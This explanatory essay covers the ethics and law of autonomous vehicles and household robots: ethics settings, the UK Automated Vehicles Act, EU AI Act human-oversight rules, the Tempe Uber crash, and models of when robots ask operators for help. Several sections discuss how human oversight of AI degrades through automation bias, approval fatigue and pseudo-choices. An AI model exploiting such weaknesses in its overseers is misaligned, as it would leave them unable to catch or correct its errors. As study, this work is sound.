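### Mandated defaults and cars without ethics settings

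Formosa (2022), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings*, compares personal and mandatory settings and argues for a combination in which cars come with mandated default settings and users have limited control over them. He draws on research into choice architecture, or how the presentation of options affects what people choose.

People often keep a default, so this arrangement could give regulators most of the benefit of a common rule while leaving some room for users who object. Suppose changing lanes were the default in Thoma's example and one user in ten switched to staying. Expected deaths over 100,000 cases would be 210, compared with 200 if nobody could switch and 300 if every car stayed.

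How much control users should have depends on the problem. A default alone might not help Ann and Ben, because both would still have reason to switch to the selfish setting if the limits allowed it. Even if a regulator chose the default carefully, that would not solve the problem of consent for users who never look at the setting.

In *No ethics settings for autonomous vehicles*, Bracanović (2019) rejects both personal and mandatory settings. Balogh, Szalai and Zvolenszky (2019) summarise his reasoning in *Artificial Intelligence*, the journal issue that contains his article. Research suggests that most passengers would choose selfish settings. He thinks neither utilitarians, who judge actions by their effect on total welfare, nor deontologists, who judge them by duties and rights, could support the result. Mandatory settings would let the government decide who lives and dies on the roads,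 and he expects both groups to object to that too.

Bracanović concludes that cars should have no ethics settings. He thinks programming a car to choose one human life over another is bound to cause serious moral damage. This makes some sense for a crash in which somebody will certainly die, because a simple rule, such as braking in a straight line, at least does not rank the possible victims.

But designers can't avoid a type decision by leaving the setting out. The car will still do something when a person stumbles at the roadside, and its designers can find out what. If it stays in its lane because they did not program it to compare the risks, 300 people can still be expected to die over 100,000 cases. Ordinary driving constantly requires a car to compare small risks, for example to set how large a gap it needs before changing lanes. Bracanović's proposal therefore works better for rare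 dilemmas with known victims than for much more common decisions about risk.

### Shared responsibility and moral luck

Many writers hold that users and designers share responsibility for what a machine does. Thoma quotes Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, who hold that distributed agency leads to distributed responsibility. Shared responsibility is easier to accept if one design can be justified from everyone's point of view.

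In the lane-changing case, if designers build cautious cars because users prefer them, it seems unfair to blame the designers for the 100 extra deaths. But if they build cars that change lanes, it seems unfair to blame a passenger for two deaths that she would not have risked. Thoma suggests that anyone who will be responsible for a decision has some claim to have designers frame it from that person's perspective. Designers cannot satisfy every such claim when different perspectives lead to different rules.

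This is a serious problem for the idea that the designers and the passenger are both responsible for the same decision, but they can still be responsible for different ones. The designers might answer for the lane-changing rule, for example, and the passenger for taking the car out with worn tyres. Neither would then have to defend a choice that made sense only from the other's point of view.

Luck is another reason not to hold individual users responsible for how their cars drive. Suppose two people own the same model and use it in the same way, but only one passes a stumbling pedestrian. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin, whose argument Thoma reports, think it would be unfair to hold the unlucky owner responsible and not the other. They would hold all users of that type of vehicle collectively responsible. Compulsory insurance already spreads the cost of accidents in a similar way,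 though not the blame.

Thoma notes that holding the manufacturer responsible would also avoid the unfairness. Luck matters less to a manufacturer because it has so many cars on the road. If its cars face the same hazard 100,000 times, it can predict fairly well how many people will die, even though nobody can predict whether a particular owner will be in a fatal crash.

### The Automated Vehicles Act 2024

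Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility by type of decision. It defines a "user-in-charge" as someone who is in an authorised self-driving vehicle, and in a position to control it, while it drives itself. This person is generally not criminally liable for how the vehicle drives.

An organisation called the authorised self-driving entity takes over much of that responsibility. Mondaq's *A Guide For Businesses Considering Self-driving Fleets* describes this entity as legally responsible for the driving system and for keeping it compliant. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that vehicles that don't need anyone ready to take over must also have a licensed operator to detect and respond to problems during the journey.

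The user-in-charge's protection has several exceptions. The table applies the main rules to a woman whose car is driving her home.

| What happens | Could she be guilty of an offence? |
|---|---|
| The car runs a red light while driving itself | No |
| She is drunk while the car drives itself | Yes: the immunity does not cover the driver's condition |
| She ignores the car's demand that she take over, and it runs a red light after the time limit | Usually yes |
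| The car stops in an illegal place, and she gets out and leaves it there | Yes |
| The car enters a toll road and nobody pays | Yes |
| She tampers with the car so that it drives itself where it has no authorisation to do so, and it runs a red light | Yes |

For most other purposes, the law treats the user-in-charge as the driver. But the Act does not treat her as having brought about the vehicle's behaviour, such as braking or swerving, if she did not in fact do so. This leaves her with responsibilities she can reasonably carry out, such as staying sober and paying the toll.

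Personal ethics settings would fit awkwardly into this scheme. A user-in-charge who had chosen an egoist setting might still have immunity if the car hit a pedestrian, because choosing an option the manufacturer provides is not tampering with the equipment. She would then have influenced the decision without being criminally responsible for the driving. Regulators would therefore have good reason to consider such a setting carefully before authorising the car.

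Since the user is no longer responsible for the driving, the government's safety standard for the vehicle matters a great deal. The Department for Transport published ten draft safety principles in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (June 2026). Self-driving vehicles would have to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which the department considers a higher standard than the average driver. Officials would judge this mainly by a vehicle's behaviour, such as how it responds to hazards. The department expects the roads as a whole to become safer if individual vehicles meet this standard.

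Thoma's example shows a possible weakness in this approach. A careful and competent driver might stay in the lane, so a car that did the same might meet the standard, even though changing lanes would save about 100 lives over 100,000 cases. Replacing bad drivers with such cars could still make the roads safer, though not as safe as they could be.

The sixth draft principle is closer to the high-level point of view. Under it, a vehicle should try to minimise risk to its occupants and other road users while avoiding a disproportionate increase in risk to any group. Changing lanes would reduce total deaths but move the risk from people on foot to people in other cars. The draft does not define "disproportionate", so somebody would have to decide whether that shift was acceptable.

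The department decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It expects early deployments to be too small for statistically significant results, and it sees no simple way to choose a fair benchmark. This makes it hard in practice for regulators to reason like the designer in Thoma's example, who knows the probabilities exactly. A regulator may have to approve a type decision years before there is enough evidence to measure its effects.

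### What is in force

The government has not yet finalised the safety principles. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* reports that officials still have to analyse the responses and that Parliament must approve the final version. techUK, a technology trade body, expects the remaining consultation on the wider framework around the turn of the year. According to Mondaq's *Self-driving Vehicles Take To The Road*, the government aims to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

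The user-in-charge rules did not come into force when the Act became law, and they apply only to vehicles authorised under it. In June, the department was still planning to consult on how authorisation would work, so the immunity is not yet in effect. Advertising rules will come sooner. According to Lewis Silkin's *Automated Vehicle Marketing Rules* (2026), from 7 January 2027 they will restrict companies' use of words such as "self-driving" and "driverless" to sell vehicles that lack official approval. This should make it harder for companies to mislead drivers into thinking they can stop watching the road.

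Passenger services have a separate permit system, which came into force on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). The national government grants the permits, but a service in London also needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) argues that Transport for London should hold the permit power. The high-level agents in Thoma's argument can therefore disagree with one another. National ministers may care most about safety and investment across the country, while a city authority must also consider whether hesitant cars will delay its buses.

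London's first robotaxi service opened in September 2026 without using the new permits. Passengers book through Uber. For now, software from the British company Wayve drives the cars while a person sits at the wheel, ready to take over. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the cars have private hire licences, which legally require a human driver. Waymo had hoped to open a full service by September, but Auto Express reports that its British launch is now unlikely before 2027.

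## Whether a person in the loop really decides

London's first robotaxis have a person at the wheel because their licences require one. Lawmakers often require a person who can watch an autonomous machine and step in. Having that person there does not guarantee that the machine's mistakes will be caught, or that a human being rather than software makes the decision, though lawmakers may want both.

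### What Article 14 requires

The best-known rule of this kind is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

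- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it, for example with a stop button that brings it to a halt in a safe state

None of this requires a person to approve each action. A robot that acts by itself while someone watches with a stop button might well comply, and that person would be on the loop rather than in it. The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

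The wording on automation bias is cautious. Providers have to help overseers stay aware that they may rely too much on the system, which is easier than preventing them from doing so. An overseer who knows she tends to agree with the machine may keep agreeing with it.

### When the duties will apply to robots

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, or a year later for some products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before the first deadline. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by their own safety laws.

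Most robots are products of that kind, but many will not come under Article 14 directly. The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the Act where Article 14 does not apply, and motor vehicles were already there. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that works on occupational risks, reports that the regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027 and that the change will only be as effective as the requirements the Commission writes. An article in Social Europe objects to the move because workers can die when the AI that is supposed to protect them fails.

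Whether a household robot comes under Article 14 or the Machinery Regulation depends on how the law classifies it. Its AI must also matter for safety. Software that detects people so the robot doesn't hit them would probably qualify, while a feature that only makes the robot more convenient would not. For systems the Act covers directly, a manufacturer that lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design stays the same.

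### What makes an approval a decision

Philosophers usually hold that someone is morally responsible for an outcome only if she contributed to it and understood the situation well enough. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, apply both conditions to people who oversee machines. In practice, an overseer needs enough time, the relevant information, at least one real alternative, the competence to judge, and the authority to refuse. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, stress the authority to refuse, since an overseer who can't challenge a system's output has to defer to it.

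Suppose the tea robot's manufacturer employs an operator to approve its swerves. The table compares the case of the running cat with a slower one, in which the robot has stopped because a cat is asleep in its path.

| What she needs | The cat is running | The cat is asleep and the robot has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Less than a second | As long as she likes, unless other robots are waiting |
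| Information | One camera picture, which may not show the child | She can turn the camera and look round the room |
| A real alternative | None, if refusing means that the robot hits the cat | She can pick the other side, or wait for the cat to move |
| Competence | She must judge how far hot tea will splash in a sharp turn | She must judge where there is room to pass |
| Authority | Her employer must accept that she will sometimes refuse | The same |

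With the running cat, she fails the first condition because her reaction time alone is too long, as it was when the user steered the robot herself. If the robot waits for her answer, it hits the cat, and if it doesn't wait, her answer makes no difference.

A choice between swerving and hitting the cat is close to what Faas and colleagues call a pseudo-choice, an option shown on the screen that couldn't resolve the situation. They cite Sarah Sterz and colleagues, who argue that oversight based on such choices is neither effective nor morally responsible, and should not satisfy laws like the AI Act.

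When the cat is asleep, the operator can meet all the conditions and still make a bad decision, such as sending the robot round the side where the child is playing. She would still be the one who made that decision.

### How well people watch and take over

In the 1940s, long before anyone sold household robots, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. The double jumps were easy enough to see, but people found it hard to keep looking for them. They missed roughly 15% in the first half hour and about a quarter after that.

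Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied automation bias in 1999 with a simulated flying task. Some participants had a computer aid that was usually right, and others had only the gauges. When the aid missed an event, participants who had it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges showed to be wrong, participants followed it about two thirds of the time. The tea robot's operator could make both mistakes. She could overlook a child because the robot hadn't flagged one, or approve a swerve even though the child was plainly in the picture.

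Drivers who take over from automation also have to work out what is going on before they can do anything useful. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control at 70 mph when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, during which a real car would travel between about 60 and 800 metres, and they took longer if they had been reading. When Christian Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers five seconds' warning of an obstacle instead of seven, the drivers reacted sooner but handled the situation less well.

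These are old results from simulators and laboratories, and today's software makes different mistakes. More recent research is largely about people who supervise AI agents, which are programs that carry out long computer tasks by themselves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews this research. Experienced programmers who oversee coding agents, for example, tend to trust an agent's plan to show what it will do, and to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. This looks a lot like the behaviour of the participants who trusted the flight aid over the gauges.

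The better a robot's plans are, the harder it is for a human to improve on them. Suppose an operator catches half of a robot's bad plans and mistakenly rejects 1% of its good ones. These invented figures show the results for 1,000 requests.

| Bad plans in 1,000 | Bad plans she lets through | Good plans she rejects | Mistakes without her | Mistakes with her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 9 | 100 | 59 |
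| 10 | 5 | About 10 | 10 | About 15 |

The same person, working equally well, prevents 41 mistakes with the worse robot and adds about five with the better one. She may still be useful with the better robot, because rejecting a good plan only makes the tea late, while letting a bad one through may result in a scalded child. She is worth having if the five bad plans she catches would do more harm than the ten delays she causes, which seems likely near children.

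### When the software removes the other options

One way to help an overseer is to remove the bad options. Faas and colleagues tested how this affects people's sense of responsibility. They recruited 280 people online to oversee a simulated delivery drone and analysed the answers of 274. Each person watched ten 40-second flight videos. In every flight the drone got into trouble, a sound signalled that the human was now in charge, and after ten seconds the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

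The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group could choose any of the six actions. For the others, a simulated AI system had greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, which left four, two or one. On the first nine flights, the right action was always available. On the tenth, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they felt for the crash on a seven-point scale.

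People with one option felt less responsible for the crash than people in any other group. They also felt that they had played less of a part in causing it and that they understood it less. There was no detectable difference among people with two, four or six options. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups either, so people with one option were not simply shifting their share of the responsibility to the developer.

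Accuracy followed the same pattern. The one-option group made better decisions than the others, but people with two options did no better than people with six. Random guessing would be more accurate with two options, so people with six were presumably ruling out the worst actions themselves. In this experiment, the software improved performance only when it left people no choice. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require human oversight in such cases, since the human adds little and may not be responsible.

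They also conclude, more hopefully, that designers can remove useless options without making people feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains. But nobody in the study could have prevented the final crash, and people with two or more options still felt more responsible for it than people with one. A company could exploit this by giving its operators a second button, so that they feel more responsible for accidents they can't prevent.

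The setting also differed from real oversight in ways that probably helped participants. All ten flights had an emergency, so nobody had to stay alert for hours while nothing happened. Participants wrote down their reasoning after each decision, which may have kept them thinking. They were novices, and no real drone could crash.

### How overseeing can make people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that long-term use of AI wears down the abilities overseers need. They describe several ways this can happen. People who have to approve one request after another stop reading them, which is called approval fatigue. People who no longer do the work themselves lose the skill to judge it. People who only watch lose track of what the system is doing, so they are poorly prepared when they suddenly have to step in.

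In 1983, long before AI agents, Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. Engineers automate the easy parts of a job and leave operators to deal with rare emergencies they now get no practice handling.

Mitchell and colleagues add that overseers' fatigue could also affect the software, because developers often train AI systems on people's approval. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident, training on those approvals will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will make the next overseer less careful. They present this as a risk and do not measure it.

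Their position paper reviews other people's research and reports no new experiment. Some of the evidence is indirect. For example, one study they cite found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which doesn't show that an operator would miss a child in a camera picture. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust.

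Much of this applies to robots. Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, where machines move physical things. An operator who answers requests from household robots could tire of the requests just as a programmer does, and she gets only the cases the robots could not handle. If 1X trains its NEO robots on what their operators do, the robots could also learn bad habits from tired operators.

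Other parts apply less well to robots. A coding agent can produce thousands of lines of text that nobody has time to read, whereas a robot's operator can take in a picture of a living room quite quickly. But software can often wait for review. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a batch of work and then showing all the changes to a person, who can reject them. Rejecting a robot's work afterwards would not undo a physical mistake such as spilling tea on a carpet.

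### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in 2004. Manufacturers or operators are usually held responsible for a machine because they could control it or predict what it would do. Matthias argued that when a machine keeps learning, sometimes nobody has enough control over it to be blamed fairly.

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers did not choose that target, the commander could not control the choice, and punishing the aircraft would be pointless. Sparrow thinks a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

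Requiring human approval ensures that somebody pressed the button, but Madeleine Clare Elish has argued that this person may take the blame for a system they barely controlled. She calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Kandikatla and Radeljić report the same worry about medicine, where doctors and even patients could become scapegoats for the errors of an opaque system.

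The tea robot's operator would be in this position if the manufacturer made her approve swerves in under a second. After an accident, the records would accurately show that a human had approved the movement, even though she had not decided anything.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. She was on the loop rather than in it, because her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

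The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States and does not assign legal blame. The table combines the report's timings with two from other sources. Smart Cities Dive gives the time when the software recognised the emergency, and *Blind Spot*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives the time when the software alerted Vasquez.

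| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The car's sensors detected Herzberg. The car was travelling at about 45 mph |
| 1.2 seconds | The software registered that a collision was imminent |
| About 1 second | Vasquez looked back at the road |
| About 0.2 seconds | The software alerted her that it was slowing down |
| 0.02 seconds | She began to steer left. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph |

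The software tracked Herzberg for all 5.6 seconds but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. When it finally registered the emergency, its design prevented it from braking hard and left emergency braking to Vasquez. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking system that Volvo had built into the car. The alert came when the car was less than four metres from Herzberg, too late for anyone to act on it.

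Vasquez could have helped only by watching the road throughout. At 45 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard (at 7 metres per second squared) stops in about 60 metres. The car's sensors detected Herzberg from roughly 110 metres away. Vasquez might not have been able to see that far at night, but the investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

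She was looking down towards a phone instead. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, an NPR story, gives two accounts of why. The authorities said she was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone. If her lawyers were right, her employer's messaging program helped to distract her.

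The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and lacking measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It described long visual distraction as a typical effect of this complacency. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one less than five months before the crash, and that its self-driving unit had no formal safety plan. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department as contributing factors.

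Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. In 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had already declined to charge Uber. One prosecutor told the court that Vasquez's only job was to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer said a crash had been bound to happen eventually with no second employee in the car.

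Vasquez had more control than the label "moral crumple zone" suggests. She could have braked at any moment, and it is reasonable to expect someone in that seat not to look at a phone for long. But Uber gave her a task that people are known to do badly, removed the colleague who might have noticed that she was distracted, and made her the only protection in an emergency. The label fits the way the courts dealt with the crash better than her part in causing it, because several failures contributed to Herzberg's death and the criminal case dealt with only one of them.

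### Designs that help people intervene

An attentive supervisor would probably have helped in Tempe, but the crash suggests that companies should not rely on attention alone. Afterward, Uber made Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking available while Uber's own software was driving, and the NTSB judged that this reduced the risk. Uber also told the investigators that its new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. If Uber is right, engineers could have handled much of the task that the company had left to Vasquez.

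Mitchell and colleagues have compiled a list of measures for people who oversee software, and many of them would suit the tea robot's operator when the robot has stopped and can wait:

- She writes down what she would do before she sees the robot's plan, so that the plan doesn't influence her first impression.
- The robot offers several routes instead of one for her to accept or reject.
- The company mixes in planted errors, such as a route that goes straight over the cat, to check that she is still looking.
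- She takes regular breaks, swaps tasks with colleagues, and sometimes steers a robot herself to keep up the skill.
- Her employer does not set targets for how many requests she answers, and does not let anyone who benefits from a quick approval do the approving.

Planted errors deal with the problem Mackworth found. If a robot proposes one dangerous route in 1,000 and she answers 200 requests a day, she will see a dangerous route about once a week. With four planted errors a day, she has something to find every couple of hours, and the company learns how many of the planted errors she misses.

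These measures have drawbacks. Planted errors and records of how long a worker takes are a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use them to decide the worker's pay. People also tend to dislike systems that make them think harder, even when those systems stop them from relying too much on the machine. Mitchell and colleagues have collected the measures from many fields but have not tested them together.

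They also can't give a person more time to decide. Germany's rule for autonomous vehicles handles this better, because the vehicle has already stopped safely, so the supervisor has time to consider a manoeuvre and a real option to refuse it. No interface will help in the case of the running cat, so a designer who wants a human to decide has to let them do so earlier.

### Why a human might decide even without better results

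Some people want a human to decide even if the human is no more accurate than the machine. Sparrow's argument supports this for weapons, because he cares whether anyone can answer for a death as well as how many people die. Kandikatla and Radeljić similarly think software should support rather than replace professionals in medicine and criminal justice, partly because decisions there involve human dignity and accountability, which algorithms may not fully capture. A patient might reasonably want to hear the reasons for a decision from a person who considered her case and could have decided otherwise.

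This argument depends on the human really deciding. Ben Green, a public policy researcher whom Kandikatla and Radeljić quote, argues that people are unable to provide the oversight that policies require of them, and that such policies make faulty systems look legitimate without fixing them. He would rather hold institutions responsible for deciding whether to use a system at all. That might have led to a better result in Tempe, where someone at Uber or in the state government could have asked before the tests began whether one person could safely watch the road alone.

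A user may also want to decide because the choice is her own business, which isn't true of a hired overseer. Even if a feeding robot could predict almost perfectly when its user wanted the next mouthful, she might still prefer to nod when she wants it. She doesn't have to be better at predicting the moment than the robot, and if she gets it wrong, she eats a little too early or too late. The moment is right partly because she picked it, so accuracy is a poor measure of such a choice.

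A less accurate human is much harder to defend when someone else would suffer from the mistakes. If an operator approves swerves that scald more children than the robot would have scalded alone, the children gain nothing from her involvement. Parents who want someone to explain what happened could learn very little from an operator who had half a second to approve the swerve, and more from the engineers who wrote the robot's rules.

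## How much autonomous operation a human-in-the-loop rule leaves

Any rule that puts humans in the loop reduces a robot's autonomous operation, because the robot stops working while it waits for an operator to decide. The size of the reduction depends mainly on how often the robots need a decision and how many operators are available to make it.

### A fleet of 200 robots

Suppose a company runs 200 household robots. Each stops to ask 3 questions an hour, and an operator needs an average of 40 seconds to answer each one. The 600 questions take 24,000 seconds of work every hour, enough to keep 6.7 operators busy all the time.

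Seven operators would be enough if the questions came at even intervals and every answer took 40 seconds. But several robots will sometimes ask at once, and some questions will take longer to answer than others. The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang worked out the standard model of such queues for telephone exchanges. It assumes that questions arrive at random, that answer times vary widely around their average, and that any free operator can take the next question in line.

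If *a* is the average number of busy operators (6.7 here) and *c* is the number on duty, the chance that a question has to wait is

C = T / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c−1)! + T), where T = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a).

The mean wait over all questions, including those answered at once, is *C* × 40 / (*c* − *a*) seconds. Waits grow very long as the spare capacity, *c* − *a*, approaches zero.

| Operators on duty | Questions that wait | Mean wait | Mean time until the robot has its answer | Time each operator is busy |
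|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 86% | 103 s | 143 s | 95% |
| 8 | 53% | 16 s | 56 s | 83% |
| 10 | 17% | 2 s | 42 s | 67% |
| 12 | 5% | 0.3 s | 40 s | 56% |

With 8 operators, each robot stands still for less than three minutes an hour on average and works the other 95% of the time. Each operator covers 25 robots, compared with about 43 vehicles per operator at Waymo. But operators take more than a minute to get to about 7% of questions.

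The model also assumes that the robots ask questions independently of one another. If a faulty software update made 50 of them ask an extra question at once, 8 operators would need about 25 minutes to clear the backlog because they have little spare capacity, while 12 would need about 6 minutes.

Hiring more operators shortens the wait for a free one, but each answer still takes 40 seconds, so it cannot help a robot that has to decide within two seconds.

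### When a question is worth asking

A company could have its robots ask less often. A simple rule is to refer a decision to a human if

(robot's error rate − human's error rate) × harm of an error > cost of the human's time + cost of the delay.

Here are two cases with invented figures, for an operator who costs £27 an hour.

| | Which way round a sleeping cat | Which side of a chair to pass |
|---|---|---|
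| Robot's error rate | 5% | 2% |
| Human's error rate | 1% | 1% |
| Harm of an error | £200 (a vet's bill) | £5 (a scuffed chair leg) |
| Expected harm avoided by asking | £8.00 | £0.05 |
| Operator's time (40 seconds) | £0.30 | £0.30 |
| Delay (the tea gets colder) | £0.20 | £0.20 |
| Should the robot ask? | Yes | No |

The error rates must be for the specific decision, because a robot that is right 99% of the time overall may be right only 60% of the time about grey shapes on a dark floor. The downside of delay includes any harm that happens while the robot waits, so under the rule, the robot should not ask about the running cat.

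If the human makes more mistakes than the robot, which can happen, the left side is negative and asking is never worthwhile, however serious the harm. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience of remote control supervised a simulated robot while it learned three tasks, and they took over when they thought it was failing. The researchers then used a reference measure of action quality to compare each human correction with the robot's own action. The human's action scored higher in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. These corrections involved moving a robot, which people find awkward to do remotely, and the same people might do much better at telling a cat from a cushion.

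The rule counts human involvement only as a way to avoid errors. It gives no weight to the user's interest in deciding for herself when the fork comes to her mouth, so designers who care about that would have to add it to the left side of the rule. They also have to put a figure on the harm. Whether engineers value an injury to a cat at £200 or £10 determines whether the robot tells anyone about the cat.

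### Robots that ask when they are uncertain

To apply any such rule, a robot needs to estimate how likely it is to be wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) describes a method for robots that plan with a language model. The model lists possible next actions and gives each a confidence score. Beforehand, engineers test the model on examples where they know the right action, and set a threshold that the right action passes in a chosen share of cases, such as 85%. The robot discards every option below the threshold. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks for help.

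Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the user has asked for "the cup". If the model gives 0.70 to the blue cup, 0.25 to the white one and 0.05 to a jug, two options exceed the threshold, so the robot asks which one to fetch. If the blue cup gets 0.90 and nothing else gets more than 0.07, the robot fetches the blue cup without asking.

As long as the human answers correctly, the robot fails only when the right action falls below the threshold. Engineers can therefore promise a success rate of at least 85%, but only for tasks like the ones they tested, and the promise doesn't cover how often the robot will ask. *Introspective Planning* (2024) gives examples of the same method asking unnecessarily and of it going ahead when it should not have. The paper's own method has the model explain which options are valid before scoring them. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review, warns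 that how often a robot asks depends heavily on where engineers set the threshold.

Occasional expert help can greatly improve a robot that performs poorly alone. In *Learning When to Ask for Help*, Igbinedion (2023) trained a navigating robot to choose between continuing alone and calling an expert. The robot succeeded less than 10% of the time alone, but 92% of the time with a real human expert, at a human interaction rate of 23%. In simulation, help from a simulated expert raised success by 38 percentage points at a 30% interaction rate.

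*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent test with people. The robot learned to predict how much progress it would make alone and how much a human would help, which is close to the left side of the rule above. Twenty people, mostly novices, each supervised a four-legged robot exploring outdoors for three ten-minute sessions, while also checking its labels for the objects it found. The robot never asked for help in one session, used a fixed rule in another, such as asking when it had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds, and used its learned predictions in the third.

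| | No requests | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Workload that people reported (out of 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned policy let the robot cover more ground with fewer interruptions, but people did not trust it more or rate its requests as more useful. More than a third of the requests still led to no useful help. The robot asked about once a minute, and 200 robots asking at that rate would send nearly 13,000 questions an hour, over 20 times as many as the imaginary company's robots send. This suggests that 3 questions an hour is optimistic for a robot in unfamiliar surroundings, although a home is easier to move through than the passages and obstacles in this experiment.

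A robot can also ask another AI model for help. In *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (2026), a robot-control model called π0.5 learned when to consult a second model, Astra. It consulted Astra in 62% of attempts at the hardest set of tasks and in 16% of attempts at an easier set, where it succeeded 98% of the time overall. In a third set, it consulted Astra in 38% of attempts, although it would have succeeded alone about 96% of the time from the points where it first asked for help. Unnecessary questions matter less when a machine answers them. A company could send routine questions to such a model and employ far fewer people, but then no person would be in the loop for those decisions.

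Better training methods can also reduce how much help robots need while learning. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports 57% fewer human interventions and a higher success rate than an earlier method on five tasks with a real robot arm, including folding a towel.

### Four ways to keep some human control

A law or a company can keep people involved in several ways, and they take different things away from the robot.

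| Arrangement | Decisions that stay human | What the robot can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every consequential decision | Each of those decisions, every time | Anything consequential that can't wait for a person, or that comes up while the connection is down |
| Veto | Whether to stop something the robot has chosen to do | Very little, unless it must pause first so that people can object |
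| Safe stop while waiting | How to continue after the robot has stopped | Finish a job that has raised a doubt if nobody answers |
| Limits on place, task and duration | Where the robot works, what it does there and for how long | Anything outside the limits, however useful |

Requiring approval takes the most time. If each household robot had to request approval once for every minute it worked, it would stand still for 40 seconds in every 100, even if an operator always picked up at once. The fleet of 200 would keep 80 operators busy. The rule also relies on software to recognise important decisions, so the robot could still make one alone if the software classed it as trivial.

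A veto lets the robot work on its own, but someone has to watch it. In *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction* (2026), giving users a button to correct a service robot raised its success rate from 55% to 86%. Some users did not notice the robot failing and never pressed the button. The users were standing close to the robot at a public event, and the researchers expect people to catch fewer failures when they are not watching all the time. Watching also takes many operators. If each could follow four robots at once, the company would need 50, compared with 8 to answer questions.

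Limits don't require anyone to be on duty. The woman who wants tea might let her robot carry hot drinks only when no child is in the room, keep it out of the nursery and have it stop work at nine. These are type decisions, and the software makes every token decision within them. Of the four arrangements, only limits give her any influence over how the robot responds to the running cat. She can't approve or veto its response in time, but she can limit its speed beforehand or forbid it to carry tea while the cat is around.

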